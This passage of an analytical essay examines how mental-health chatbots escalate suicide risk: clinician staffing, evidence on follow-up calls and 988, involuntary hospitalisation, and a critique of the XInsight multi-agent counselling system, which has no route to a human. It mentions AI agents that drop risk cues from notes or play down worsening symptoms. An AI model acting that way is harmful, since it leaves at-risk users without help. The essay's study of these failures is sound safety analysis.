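Weekday office hours would be a poor fit for this kind of service. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants in the Therabot trial used the chatbot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night.

A service that cannot staff those hours could close during them. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* proposes a system in which a trained volunteer follows every conversation, and which shuts down whenever no volunteer is available. A human would see every disclosure. But Ruth could not use the service at two in the morning, and she might turn to a general-purpose chatbot that alerts nobody.

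### Reading first, or already being there

Sona's clinicians tried to contact everyone who triggered an alert, but those at the mental health company Spring Health read the conversation before deciding whether to call. In a two-week pilot of Spring Health's chatbot with 125 adults, a classifier monitored conversations in real time and sent each alert to a clinician, who reviewed the transcript within two hours (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*).

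Ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Five alerts were raised because a participant might harm themselves, but the clinicians found no suicidal thoughts in any of those conversations. Some participants had talked about death in another context, such as a panic attack, and others had mentioned a risk factor, such as feeling like a burden. None of the ten alerts led to a call.

The researchers, who work for Spring Health, excluded people with suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, people with serious mental illness and people in therapy. They acknowledge that the workload could be different if such people took part, so the pilot is not good evidence that a supervised chatbot rarely needs anyone to make calls. It does show that a quick reading of the transcript can spare people a call they don't need. But a clinician who has up to two hours to read it may be too late for someone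 in immediate danger.

The Therabot trial used much closer supervision. A review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, describes the trial's human oversight as the most rigorous among the chatbots it covered, most of which had no reported human monitoring. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, including medical advice. The trial had 210 participants, but some were on a waiting list and did not use Therabot during the trial.

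When Therabot's crisis detector found a high-risk message, a flashing button linked directly to 911, the 988 crisis line and a text line, while a member of the care team called or texted the user. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that Therabot kept talking even to users who refused further help and ignored the team's calls. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept using something they were already willing to engage with.

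Reading every conversation lets staff catch mistakes that no detector has flagged, but it takes a lot of time. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each over four weeks, so 100 such users would send 26,000. At ten seconds for each message and the chatbot's reply, staff would need about 72 hours to read them all. For 100,000 users, they would need about 72,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 450 people over the four weeks.

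Another approach is to have a human in the conversation before anything goes wrong. Supportiv, an American company, runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, joined by a trained moderator. Software flags possible suicidal thoughts, and the moderator then asks the user about them directly. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's 2024 chats in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*. Among users at acute risk, moderators began the risk questions an average of 71 seconds after the software's flag. Because they were already in the chat, they didn't have to reach the user by telephone.

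But Supportiv's moderators are not clinicians. When a user says that they want to kill themselves now, or can't commit to staying safe, the moderator sends them to a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services. This happens an average of about four minutes after the last risk question, partly because the conversation often continues. The user talks to a human almost at once, but then gets a referral that they may not follow. All the authors are current or former employees of Supportiv.

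### How many clinicians it would take

Suppose a counselling service has 100,000 users like those in Sona's second group. In 30 days, it would receive

284 ÷ 650 × 100,000 ≈ 43,700 alerts.

The table assumes that each alert takes 20 minutes of a clinician's time and that a full-time clinician works 160 hours in 30 days. Neither figure is a finding from the study.

| Source of the alert | Alerts in 30 days | Clinician hours | Full-time clinicians |
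|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 36,000 | 12,000 | 75 |
| Conversation | about 7,700 | about 2,600 | 16 |
| Both | about 43,700 | about 14,600 | 91 |

Twenty minutes may be too little. Let *r* be the share of alerts that end in contact, and suppose that an alert takes 45 minutes if the person responds, including the assessment and notes, and 15 minutes if they never do. The average time per alert in minutes is then

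45*r* + 15(1 − *r*).

If clinicians reach people after 35% of alerts, as at Sona, each alert takes about 25 minutes on average, and the service needs around 115 clinicians. If they reached people after 70% of alerts, the average would rise to 36 minutes and the service would need around 165 clinicians. A company that only has to attempt contact therefore saves money when people don't answer, and has little financial reason to find out why they didn't.

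These totals are too high for a general group of users because the second group all had symptoms. On the first questionnaire, 20.5% of them triggered an alert, compared with 13% of the first group. If every kind of alert fell in the same proportion, the service would receive about 27,700 alerts and need 58 clinicians, at 20 minutes per alert. Even the first group had volunteered to try a mental wellness app, so it may have had more problems than the general public. In the trial that completed 40 of 41 assessments, 3.7% of the first questionnaires triggered an alert.

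The study's schedule also inflated the number of alerts. Everyone filled in the questionnaire when they joined, which produced 133 of the 234 questionnaire alerts, and the follow-up a month later added more. An established service would have fewer new users each month and could question existing users less often, though its information about them would then be older.

Data from Cerebral, a large telehealth company, suggest a much lower figure for messages alone. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes software that searched Cerebral patients' chat messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or danger to others. In October 2022, 32,803 patients sent messages, and the software flagged about 780 of them for specialists to review, an estimate based on the published accuracy figures.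 At the same rate, 100,000 people would produce about 2,400 flags a month, enough work for five clinicians. But Cerebral's patients also used the chat to reschedule appointments and ask about medication, so they probably disclosed less per message than people do to a counselling chatbot.

Cerebral's specialists also reviewed messages quickly, typically 8 to 13 minutes after a patient sent them, compared with more than nine hours before the company introduced the software. These times don't include how long it took for someone to speak to the patient.

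The figures in Sona's study may be too low for some services. Most participants had jobs, which tends to go with a lower risk of suicide, and some may have kept quiet because the app had told them that an honest answer might lead to a call.

A small service would mostly be paying clinicians to wait. A service with 650 users, like Sona's second group, would generate about 95 hours of work a month if each alert took 20 minutes, but keeping one clinician on duty at all hours takes 720 hours a month, or four and a half full-time jobs. Several small services could share an on-call team, provided its clinicians could lawfully practise wherever the users were.

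### Fewer alerts or better contact

The questionnaire produced most of the alerts, and many were about people who were not in immediate danger. In the second group, 30 of the 71 ASQ assessments were negative. Of the people clinicians reached, 72% in the first group and at least 60% in the second were already receiving mental health care.

Glasner and colleagues therefore suggest that users instead answer the ASQ on screen when they join. A clinician would immediately contact anyone with an acute positive result. Anyone else who screened positive would receive safety-planning resources, and the service would coordinate with their own therapist if they had one.

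If 1.3% of the people who triggered alerts were acute positives, a service with 100,000 users like Sona's second group would have about 350 people to contact urgently each month, instead of 26,500. But the 1.3% is based on one case, and its interval runs from 0.03% to 7.2%, so the number could be anywhere from 8 to 1,900, which is too uncertain to base a staffing plan on.

This approach would have an advantage for people like the one person in the study who screened acute positive, who filled in questionnaires but didn't answer the telephone. But a list of resources can't replace the clinician's assessment that should follow any positive ASQ. Glasner and colleagues also say researchers should test an on-screen ASQ before services use it. Involving the user's therapist would take extra work, because Sona's alert system does not exchange data with outside health records.

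### An attempt can be guaranteed, contact cannot

A service controls everything that happens until Ruth's telephone rings. Its software can alert a clinician to every flag, as happened with all 365 flags in the Sona study, and can keep reminding clinicians until they record an outcome. With enough staff, the service can also promise that someone will try to contact her within an hour, on any day of the week. A law could fairly require all of this and punish a company that failed to do it.

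A law cannot make Ruth answer a clinician's call. If the law required companies to put every flagged user in touch with a clinician, Sona would have failed to comply for 58% of the people flagged in its second group, even though its clinicians made the required attempts. A company penalised for each person it didn't reach might send the police more often, or turn away anyone who seemed likely to need a call. If the law required only an attempt, a company could comply by making one call that went unanswered.

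Live handover makes contact more likely because the clinician joins while Ruth is still in the conversation. But a clinician has to be free at that moment, and Ruth could still close the window.

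## Whether contact with a clinician helps, and when it harms

Trials of follow-up contact suggest that talking to a clinician could lower Ruth's chance of a suicide attempt, although the people in most of those trials had already made one. The evidence of harm is mostly about sending police or confining people in hospital without their consent, rather than about talking to a clinician.

Each level of escalation has a rough equivalent in human services, but researchers have measured different outcomes at each.

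| Level | Closest evidence from human services | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The launch of the 988 crisis line | Suicide deaths across the population |
| Live handover | Conversations with crisis counsellors by phone or text | Distress and suicidal thoughts, before and after |
| Clinician outreach | Safety plans and follow-up contact after a hospital visit | Mostly suicide attempts in the following months |
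| Emergency contact | Emergency dispatches and involuntary hospitalisation | How often they happen, and deaths within three months |

### Follow-up calls and safety plans

*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes a 2018 study of 1,640 emergency patients at Veterans Affairs hospitals. Some made a safety plan with staff and then received structured telephone calls, while others received usual care. Over six months, the patients given the plan and calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour and roughly twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment.

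*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a randomised trial, but it was quasi-experimental, so patients were not randomly assigned to get the calls. If those who got them also had better care in other ways, that may explain some of the benefit. The same article cites a randomised trial in eight emergency departments. When the departments increased screening and safety planning for adults, suicides and suicide-related healthcare visits fell by 43%. That total combines deaths with visits, which are far more common, so it could fall a long way without any change in deaths.

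*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials with 9,552 participants. The interventions included short courses of therapy, safety plans, telephone calls, letters and postcards. In the 23 trials that counted further suicide attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the intervention (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.95). Suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations. The reviewers found no clear effect on self-harm or on whether people later used mental health services. Death by suicide was not among their five main outcomes, but they mention pioneering work in which simple follow-up letters reduced suicide deaths.

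An odds ratio doesn't show how many attempts a service would prevent. If *q* is the share of people who would otherwise attempt suicide, the share who do so with the intervention is

0.72*q* ÷ (1 − *q* + 0.72*q*).

If 15% of patients would otherwise make another suicide attempt, the intervention would reduce this to about 11.3%, or 37 fewer people per 1,000 (interval 6 to 63). If only 1% of a chatbot's flagged users would attempt suicide, the same odds ratio would mean about 3 fewer per 1,000. At 20 minutes a case, clinicians would need about 333 hours to handle 1,000 cases and prevent those three attempts, which many health services would probably consider worthwhile.

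But the odds ratio may not apply to chatbot users. Homan and colleagues excluded trials of people who, like Ruth, had suicidal thoughts but had never attempted suicide. Most participants had also just been treated by the service that contacted them, so a call would have surprised them less than it surprised some of Sona's users. The trials were of mixed quality, with some concerns about bias in 22 and a high risk of bias in 7.

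### Can software do the same?

A chatbot can help Ruth write a safety plan at any hour, so it matters whether the plan works without follow-up calls. In *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) found five studies of safety planning on its own, which together showed no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. Five studies with a moderate to high risk of bias can't rule out a benefit, and adults may respond differently. But *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, also found that safety plans appeared to work better with follow-up calls or coordinated care than alone.

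There is less evidence on chatbots themselves. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues includes one pilot randomised trial, of a purpose-built chatbot called Jaspr Health in emergency departments. The chatbot improved the delivery of recommended care, but these patients already had clinicians nearby. Another team adapted GPT-4 to follow a crisis-intervention model and reported high ratings for emotional support, safety and effectiveness. Such ratings don't show that a chatbot reduces suicide attempts. In the Replika survey, some users credited the chatbot with helping them avoid suicide, but Elbarbary and colleagues rate the survey's risk of bias as a high concern.

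Web-based programmes without a chatbot have a slightly longer record. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five studies of online education, some with counselling, and found promising but inconsistent results. A chatbot's support may well help some suicidal users, but this evidence doesn't justify using it in place of a follow-up call. A trial could test fairly directly whether follow-up calls add any benefit by having the chatbot write a safety plan with every user, then randomly assigning half of them to calls from a clinician.

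### What crisis lines achieve

Crisis counsellors talk to people during the crisis, as in a live handover. Spahn and colleagues found nine studies of telephone lines and seven of text-based help. Almost all reported that people were less distressed or less suicidal by the end. In one study of a Canadian text service, distress fell during the exchange. The exception was a moderated online forum where users supported each other. Afterwards, 35% felt better, 12% felt worse and the rest noticed no change.

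Most of these studies compare the same person before and after a call. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. In a study of follow-up calls to 550 people who had contacted an American crisis line, 79% said the follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves, but nobody can observe what they would have done without those calls.

After the 988 Lifeline launched in July 2022, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% lower than projected, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Researchers used trends since 1999 to project 39,901 deaths between the launch and December 2024, and the actual number was 35,529. Deaths were 18.2% below projections in the ten states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below in the ten where they rose least. The researchers found no similar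 fall among young people in England, which had no comparable launch.

The finding is less impressive when the two groups of states are compared. Monthly calls rose by 146% in the first group and 24% in the second. If deaths had fallen in proportion to the rise in calls, they would have fallen by about 3% in the second group, not 10.6%. A straight line through the two groups implies a fall of about 9% in a state where calls had not risen. Two points make a crude line, but it suggests that something other than extra calls accounts for much of the decline. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer of Syracuse University said in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with higher uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention was more positive about the study but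 also wanted other researchers to replicate it, as Shastri (2026) reported in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*.

A crisis line helps only people who contact it. 988 has received over 23 million calls, texts and chats (KFF, *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, 2026), but fewer than one in five people in crisis use it (Wise, *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, 2026). In a 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, only 6% of adults in serious psychological distress had ever used it for themselves. If 988 helps the people who contact it, that is good evidence for connecting Ruth to a counsellor, but weaker evidence for showing her the number.

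### Does the helper need a licence?

Studies of crisis lines also test whether the person who answers must be a clinician. One study in the review by Spahn and colleagues compared volunteers with paid staff on 1,206 Canadian calls and found no significant difference in how callers fared. In another study, of 1,507 calls, callers improved more when the counsellor had completed a suicide-intervention course called ASIST.

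These studies suggest that training matters more than employment status. But paid crisis-line staff need not be licensed clinicians, so the first study doesn't directly compare clinicians with lay helpers. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that none exists. Similarly, for the trials of longer-term contact, Homan and colleagues describe interventions that either clinicians or trained paraprofessionals can deliver. At least for the conversation itself, current evidence supports requiring a trained human about as much as it supports requiring a licensed clinician.

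### When a crisis line sends help without consent

Under 988's policy, counsellors must contact emergency services as a last resort, when a person at imminent risk won't or can't take steps to stay safe, or when an attempt is under way. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed reports from some of the line's crisis centres. Counsellors sent emergency help on 38,759 of about 1.97 million calls, or 2%. The person had agreed to it in 16,779 cases and had not agreed in 16,402. In most of the rest, responders could not find the person.

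Involuntary dispatch therefore happened on about one call in 120, but on about one in four calls where the counsellor judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The 2% figure is reassuring to someone who wants to talk about a bad week, but it would understate Ruth's chance of involuntary dispatch if she had a plan and intended to act on it.

Centres also differ widely in how often they send emergency help. In 2007, one sent it on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of this gap is presumably due to differences between callers, but a person's chance of meeting a police officer may depend partly on which centre answers the call.

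Doing too little is also dangerous. Researchers who listened to crisis line calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way, and counsellors sent emergency help in only six. The crisis line wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response. Talking with the caller can sometimes remove the need to send emergency help. In a later study of 491 imminent-risk calls, counsellors judged that they had reduced the danger enough to make this unnecessary in 192.

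It is harder to establish what happens after the dispatch. CBS News reported that the data don't show what share of involuntary rescues involved police rather than paramedics. 988 Lifeline's training requirements for counsellors (2024) state that encounters between armed police and people in distress can end in injury or death. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) opposes non-consensual intervention altogether, citing harm from police and psychiatric hospitals. It is an advocacy report, so it is better evidence that such harms occur than of how often they do. To judge welfare checks properly, researchers would need to follow people for months after the visit and compare them with similar people who weren't visited.

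### Involuntary hospitalisation of borderline cases

A welfare check can end in admission to a psychiatric hospital. In the first three months after discharge, the suicide rate is about 100 times the global average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Beyond risk*. That doesn't show that hospitals cause suicides, because hospitals admit the people in most danger. The same problem affects most research on involuntary care. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish study, notes that most earlier work found a higher risk of suicide afterwards, while a few studies found a lower risk or no link.

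*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone arrives at an emergency department there for an involuntary evaluation, the next available physician takes the case, so the assignment is close to random. Physicians near the lenient end hospitalise 64% of the patients they evaluate, and those near the strict end hospitalise 93%, according to the researchers' shorter account of the same title (Liberty Street Economics, 2025).

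The effect of hospitalisation is then, in simplified form,

(death rate with strict physicians − death rate with lenient physicians) ÷ (share hospitalised by strict physicians − share hospitalised by lenient physicians).

Imagine that each kind of physician sees 10,000 patients. The strict ones hospitalise 9,300 and the lenient ones 6,400, a difference of 2,900. If 29 more of the strict physicians' patients die, the calculation attributes those deaths to the 2,900 extra hospitalisations, an increase of one percentage point. (The 29 deaths are invented to match the size of the real result.)

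Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalisation raised the risk of dying by suicide or drug overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. It also raised the chance of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%. Earnings fell, and more people used homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year. The study did not find that hospitalisation led people to take their medication more reliably or attend more outpatient care.

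These results apply only to the roughly 43% of patients whom some physicians would hospitalise and others would release, not to those whom every physician would admit. The findings are preliminary and come from one county, and the sample includes people reported as a danger to others. The method also assumes that strict and lenient physicians differ only in whom they hospitalise. If lenient physicians were also better at calming patients or arranging follow-up, the estimate would make hospitalisation look more harmful than it is.

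Even so, this is the best available reason to think that escalation could cause deaths. If a service's emergency contacts led to 100 involuntary hospitalisations of borderline patients, and the estimate held for them, about one more person would die within three months. Physicians almost always referred the patients they released to voluntary outpatient care, so the study compares involuntary hospitalisation with an offer of voluntary care. It gives no reason to avoid telephoning Ruth, who can decline to talk.

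### Fear of the consequences

Ruth may not distinguish so clearly between a call and what could follow it. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (Ueda, Heflin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,894 American adults aged 18 to 50. About half worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 48% worried that they would be forced to go to hospital. Nearly a third feared that the call would not stay private.

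Only 58% of people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year said they would be likely to use 988, compared with 74% of everyone else. Their odds of saying so were still about half as high after the researchers adjusted for other differences (odds ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.70). The survey measured intentions, and it can't show that fear of police or hospital caused the gap, because hopelessness could have the same effect.

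Fear can also make people hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician they already see. *Safety Planning*, a review, warns that patients who have signed a no-suicide contract may do this because they don't want to disappoint the clinician by breaking it.

### Would people still tell a chatbot?

Miers and Yeh believe that people are more candid with software, and Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she hid from her therapist. Ueda-Ballmer told Scientific American that in another of her surveys, of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than the 988 crisis line as a possible source of support. But considering a chatbot for support is different from telling it about suicidal thoughts, and none of this shows what people would do if they knew a clinician might call.

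Two findings bear on that question indirectly. On a Canadian suicide-prevention website that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, many users dropped out when the site asked for personal information before connecting them to help. But the Sona app warned all its users that a clinician might contact them, and 26% of the second group still gave answers or had conversations that triggered an alert. Because everyone saw the warning, we can't tell how many more would have disclosed without it.

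An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning new users of a counselling chatbot to one of four notices:

- the chatbot may show you a helpline, and nobody will contact you;
- the chatbot may offer to bring a counsellor into the chat;
- a clinician may call you;
- a clinician may call you, and may contact emergency services if your life is in immediate danger.

Each notice would have to be true, so each group would get the service its notice described. Everyone would answer the same screening questions in the app. A month later, an independent team would repeat the questions anonymously and promise that no answer would lead to a call. If the four groups gave similar anonymous answers but different answers in the app, the differences in the app would show how much each notice made people conceal.

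The sample would need to be large but not impractical. Suppose 20% of users disclose suicidal thoughts under the first notice, close to the share of Sona's second group who triggered an alert on their first questionnaire. The researchers would need about 1,440 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%. Detecting a difference in suicide attempts would require far more people.

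Some loss of disclosure would be tolerable if the calls helped enough. Let *r* be the share of people who benefit from a helpline number after disclosing, *k* the share who benefit from talking to a clinician, and *c* the share whom clinicians reach. If everyone else still gets the helpline number, outreach helps more people than referral as long as disclosure falls by less than

1 − *r* ÷ (*ck* + (1 − *c*)*r*).

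If *c* is 42%, as in Sona's second group, and we use invented values of 10% for *r* and 25% for *k*, the limit is a fall of about 39%. If talking to a clinician helps only 15% of people rather than 25%, the limit drops to 17%. The formula assumes that people who stay silent are at average risk. This probably overstates the case for outreach, because the people with most reason to fear a call may also be in the most danger.

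## Whether the Recording and Routing agents meet the clinical standard

*XInsight* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-based counselling system in enough detail to check it against clinicians' duties. The system divides a counsellor's work among several language-model agents, including one that takes notes and another that chooses the therapy. No agent is assigned to detect suicide risk, and none can bring in a human.

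### Five agents and three stages

XInsight takes a client through three stages, called exploration, insight and action.

In the exploration stage, the Exploration agent learns about the client. It can check her mood, correct misconceptions about mental health, set goals, examine negative thoughts or encourage meaningful daily activities. The Recording agent turns this conversation into a case form, which covers her background, her reasons for coming and first ideas about the causes of her problems.

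In the insight stage, the Routing agent reads the case form and picks one of three therapies. Solution-focused brief therapy builds on the client's strengths and on times when the problem was less severe. Cognitive behavioural therapy restructures unhelpful thoughts and beliefs. Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy teaches the client to notice and accept thoughts and feelings. The Therapeutic agent delivers the chosen therapy, and the Recording agent writes a therapy record.

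In the action stage, the Consolidation agent reviews the client's progress and helps her fit new skills into daily life. The Recording agent then writes a relapse prevention plan.

With Qwen3 14B as its underlying language model, XInsight scored 57.96 out of 72 on a scale for the quality of cognitive behavioural therapy, as rated by another language model, GPT-4o. The score fell to 50.11 when Wang and colleagues replaced the Recording agent's structured notes with plain summaries, a bigger fall than from removing any of the three stages. These scores show that the notes help XInsight follow a course of therapy, but notes that do this can still leave out a sign of suicide risk.

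### The Routing agent can only choose a therapy

The Routing agent's rule is

*S*\* = argmax E[*R*(*S* | *F*)], with *S* in {solution-focused, cognitive behavioural, mindfulness-based}.

*F* is the case form, *R*(*S* | *F*) is how well school *S* suits the client whom the form describes, and E is the expected value. "Argmax" means that the agent picks the school with the highest expected suitability, even if all three are a poor fit. If Ruth has written that she is thinking of killing herself, and the three schools score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented figures), she gets the therapy that scored 0.30.

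Better detection would not change this. Even with "Ruth is in immediate danger" on the first line of the case form, the Routing agent would still have to output the name of a therapy, because it has no option to stop and call a person. By contrast, the agents in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) can output "escalate", and a case that all of them escalate goes to a human clinician.

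Adding a fourth option to the same rule probably wouldn't be enough either. Suppose that calling a person has a suitability of 1.0 if Ruth is suicidal and 0.1 if she isn't, and that cognitive behavioural therapy has 0.1 and 0.8. If the agent puts the probability that she is suicidal at 12%, the expected values are

calling a person: 0.12 × 1.0 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.21

cognitive behavioural therapy: 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.72.

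The Routing agent would choose therapy by a wide margin, and would keep choosing it until the probability reached about 44%. The suitability figures are invented. A hard constraint would have to apply before the agent compared the options.

### The choice comes late

The Routing agent works from the case form, which the Recording agent writes after an exploration stage of up to 15 turns. If Ruth discloses suicidal thoughts in her third turn and each turn takes two minutes, the Routing agent could first receive a record of it 24 minutes later. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) recommends that counsellors on phone, chat and text ask about suicide within roughly the first five minutes, to find out whether it is safe to continue the conversation. A counselling website might reasonably allow a little longer, since people contact a crisis line because they are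 in crisis, but the Exploration agent has no step for asking about suicide.

XInsight's conversations average 53.7 turns, so if exploration takes at most 15, nearly 40 come after it. What Ruth says in those turns goes into the therapy record, which the routing rule doesn't use. XInsight can update the case form during the conversation, and the Routing agent could perhaps run again on the new version, but it would have the same three options.

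### What the F1 scores measure

Wang and colleagues report that the Routing agent is highly accurate, with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.98. For each therapy, precision is the share of clients sent to it who belonged there, and recall is the share of clients who belonged there whom the agent sent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Therapy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
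|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mindfulness-based | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Solution-focused | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The agent sent 19% of the clients who belonged in cognitive behavioural therapy to solution-focused therapy instead, and these errors made up most of its mistakes. I doubt many clinicians would worry much about them, since those clients still get a recognised form of counselling.

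In this test, the correct answer for a suicidal client would also be a therapy, and the agent would get full marks for choosing it. It could therefore score 1.00 on every measure while sending every suicidal client to do mindfulness exercises. These figures do not measure the agent's sensitivity to suicide risk, although they are easy to mistake for it.

### How an ambiguous remark could get lost

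Suppose Ruth has been talking about work, and in her sixth turn she writes, "I spent the weekend clearing out the flat, so my sister won't have to deal with it." She may be about to move house, or she may be thinking of suicide, and a good counsellor would ask. SAMHSA's *Addressing Suicidal Thoughts And Behaviors in Substance Abuse Treatment* (2009), guidance from the US agency for mental health and addiction services, states that even basic programmes should train all clinical staff to recognise indirect as well as direct expressions of suicidal thoughts. The rest of this example is also invented but follows the published steps.

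The Exploration agent chooses its reply from five kinds of response. One kind encourages daily activities, so the agent might congratulate Ruth on a productive weekend.

The Recording agent compresses the client's turn into a short structured note with topics and keywords. It might write "Client cleared out her flat; close to her sister" and add the topics "daily activities" and "family". The note is accurate but leaves out "so my sister won't have to deal with it", which was the only reason to worry.

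The system converts the information, topics and keywords in the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, so that other agents can search for it. A search by meaning therefore can't pick up what the note left out.

The case form in the published example includes the client's background, reason for visit, type of problem, core beliefs and a plan for the consultation. The clear-out doesn't obviously belong under any of these. It might appear as a sign of motivation, or not at all. The Routing agent receives only the form.

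**The retrieval.** Two weeks later, Ruth writes that she feels calm because everything is taken care of. Next to the earlier remark, this would be alarming. The Therapeutic agent requests notes on the topic "mood". The system first sets aside every note without that topic, including the one about the flat. Had the note carried the right topic, the system would have compared its embedding *E*ᵢ with the embedding of the request, *E*_q, by cosine similarity,

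(*E*_q · *E*ᵢ) ÷ (|*E*_q| × |*E*ᵢ|),

and returned only the closest few notes. If it returns three, and the similarities are 0.81, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.52, the note about the flat comes fourth.

The ranking gives no extra weight to danger, so three notes about low mood could displace even an explicit note that Ruth was thinking of killing herself.

XInsight might still respond to Ruth's suicide risk, but it has no step that ensures this. A capable language model might ask her what she meant, and the Recording agent might put her answer at the top of the case form. If she says outright that she is suicidal, the model may well suggest a helpline, as nearly all the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested did.

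Even a successful search can mislead the agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents' memories go wrong, includes scenarios in which an agent recalls its earlier reassurance and uses it to play down worsening symptoms. If XInsight had once noted that Ruth's low mood was a normal reaction to losing her job, it might retrieve that note after the explanation had stopped being true.

The published case study has a less subtle example, in which a 44-year-old worker with anxiety and depression tells XInsight that everything is falling apart and there is no way to stop it. XInsight helps him see the thought as overly pessimistic, which is ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy. But hopelessness in a depressed client is also a reason to ask about suicide. The excerpts don't include that question, though they are abridged and the subject may have come up elsewhere.

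### How often AI notes leave things out

I know of no measurement of how often the Recording agent loses a sign of risk. The nearest evidence comes from AI scribes, which write notes from recordings of medical appointments.

Ontario's procurement agency gave 20 approved AI scribes the same two simulated recordings. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, including six that did so in both. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, physicians objected that the tests dated from 2024 and that doctors are expected to check the notes. Both objections are fair, and newer models have probably improved. But the second objection doesn't apply to XInsight, because its workflow has no step where a person checks the notes.

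A second model checking the agents' work might miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models, comparing medical notes with the transcript, gave a note with an error a lower score than the complete note. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. Eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a single fact had been removed.

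The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method still caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. Ruth's remark might be harder to catch than most, because the note would pass if it and the list both said "cleared out her flat".

Models also disagree about which details matter. When two models graded the importance of the same details without a written guide, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders with a guide reached 0.66, though the models and details were also different. A Recording agent would presumably need a similar guide to rate a hint of suicide above a hobby.

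Human notes are flawed too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. But a counsellor who takes poor notes was in the room and may still remember Ruth's tone a week later, whereas XInsight's later agents depend heavily on the Recording agent's notes.

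The losses may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that omissions in AI replies to mental-health questions cluster in replies to prompts about crisis and suicidal ideation, where people tend to tell a story without stating the clinical facts. This evidence is only suggestive, because writing replies is a different task from writing notes.

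A complete note helps Ruth only if someone acts on it. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from matched primary care visits. Notes by AI scribes included more psychiatric symptoms, but those visits were less likely than visits without a scribe to lead to a referral, a new diagnosis or an antidepressant (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.95). The study can't show that the scribes caused the difference, but it suggests that fuller records don't by themselves lead to more action, even when a doctor is present.

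### A relapse prevention plan is not a safety plan

XInsight's relapse prevention plan looks a little like a safety plan, and Wang and colleagues say it covers "risk management". *Stanley-Brown Safety Plan* (Stanley and Brown, 2021) is the usual form for a safety plan. The table compares its six steps with the plan in XInsight's case study.

| Step in a safety plan | Closest item in XInsight's sample | Difference |
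|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Insomnia, appetite loss, irritability | Signs of relapse, not of a suicidal crisis |
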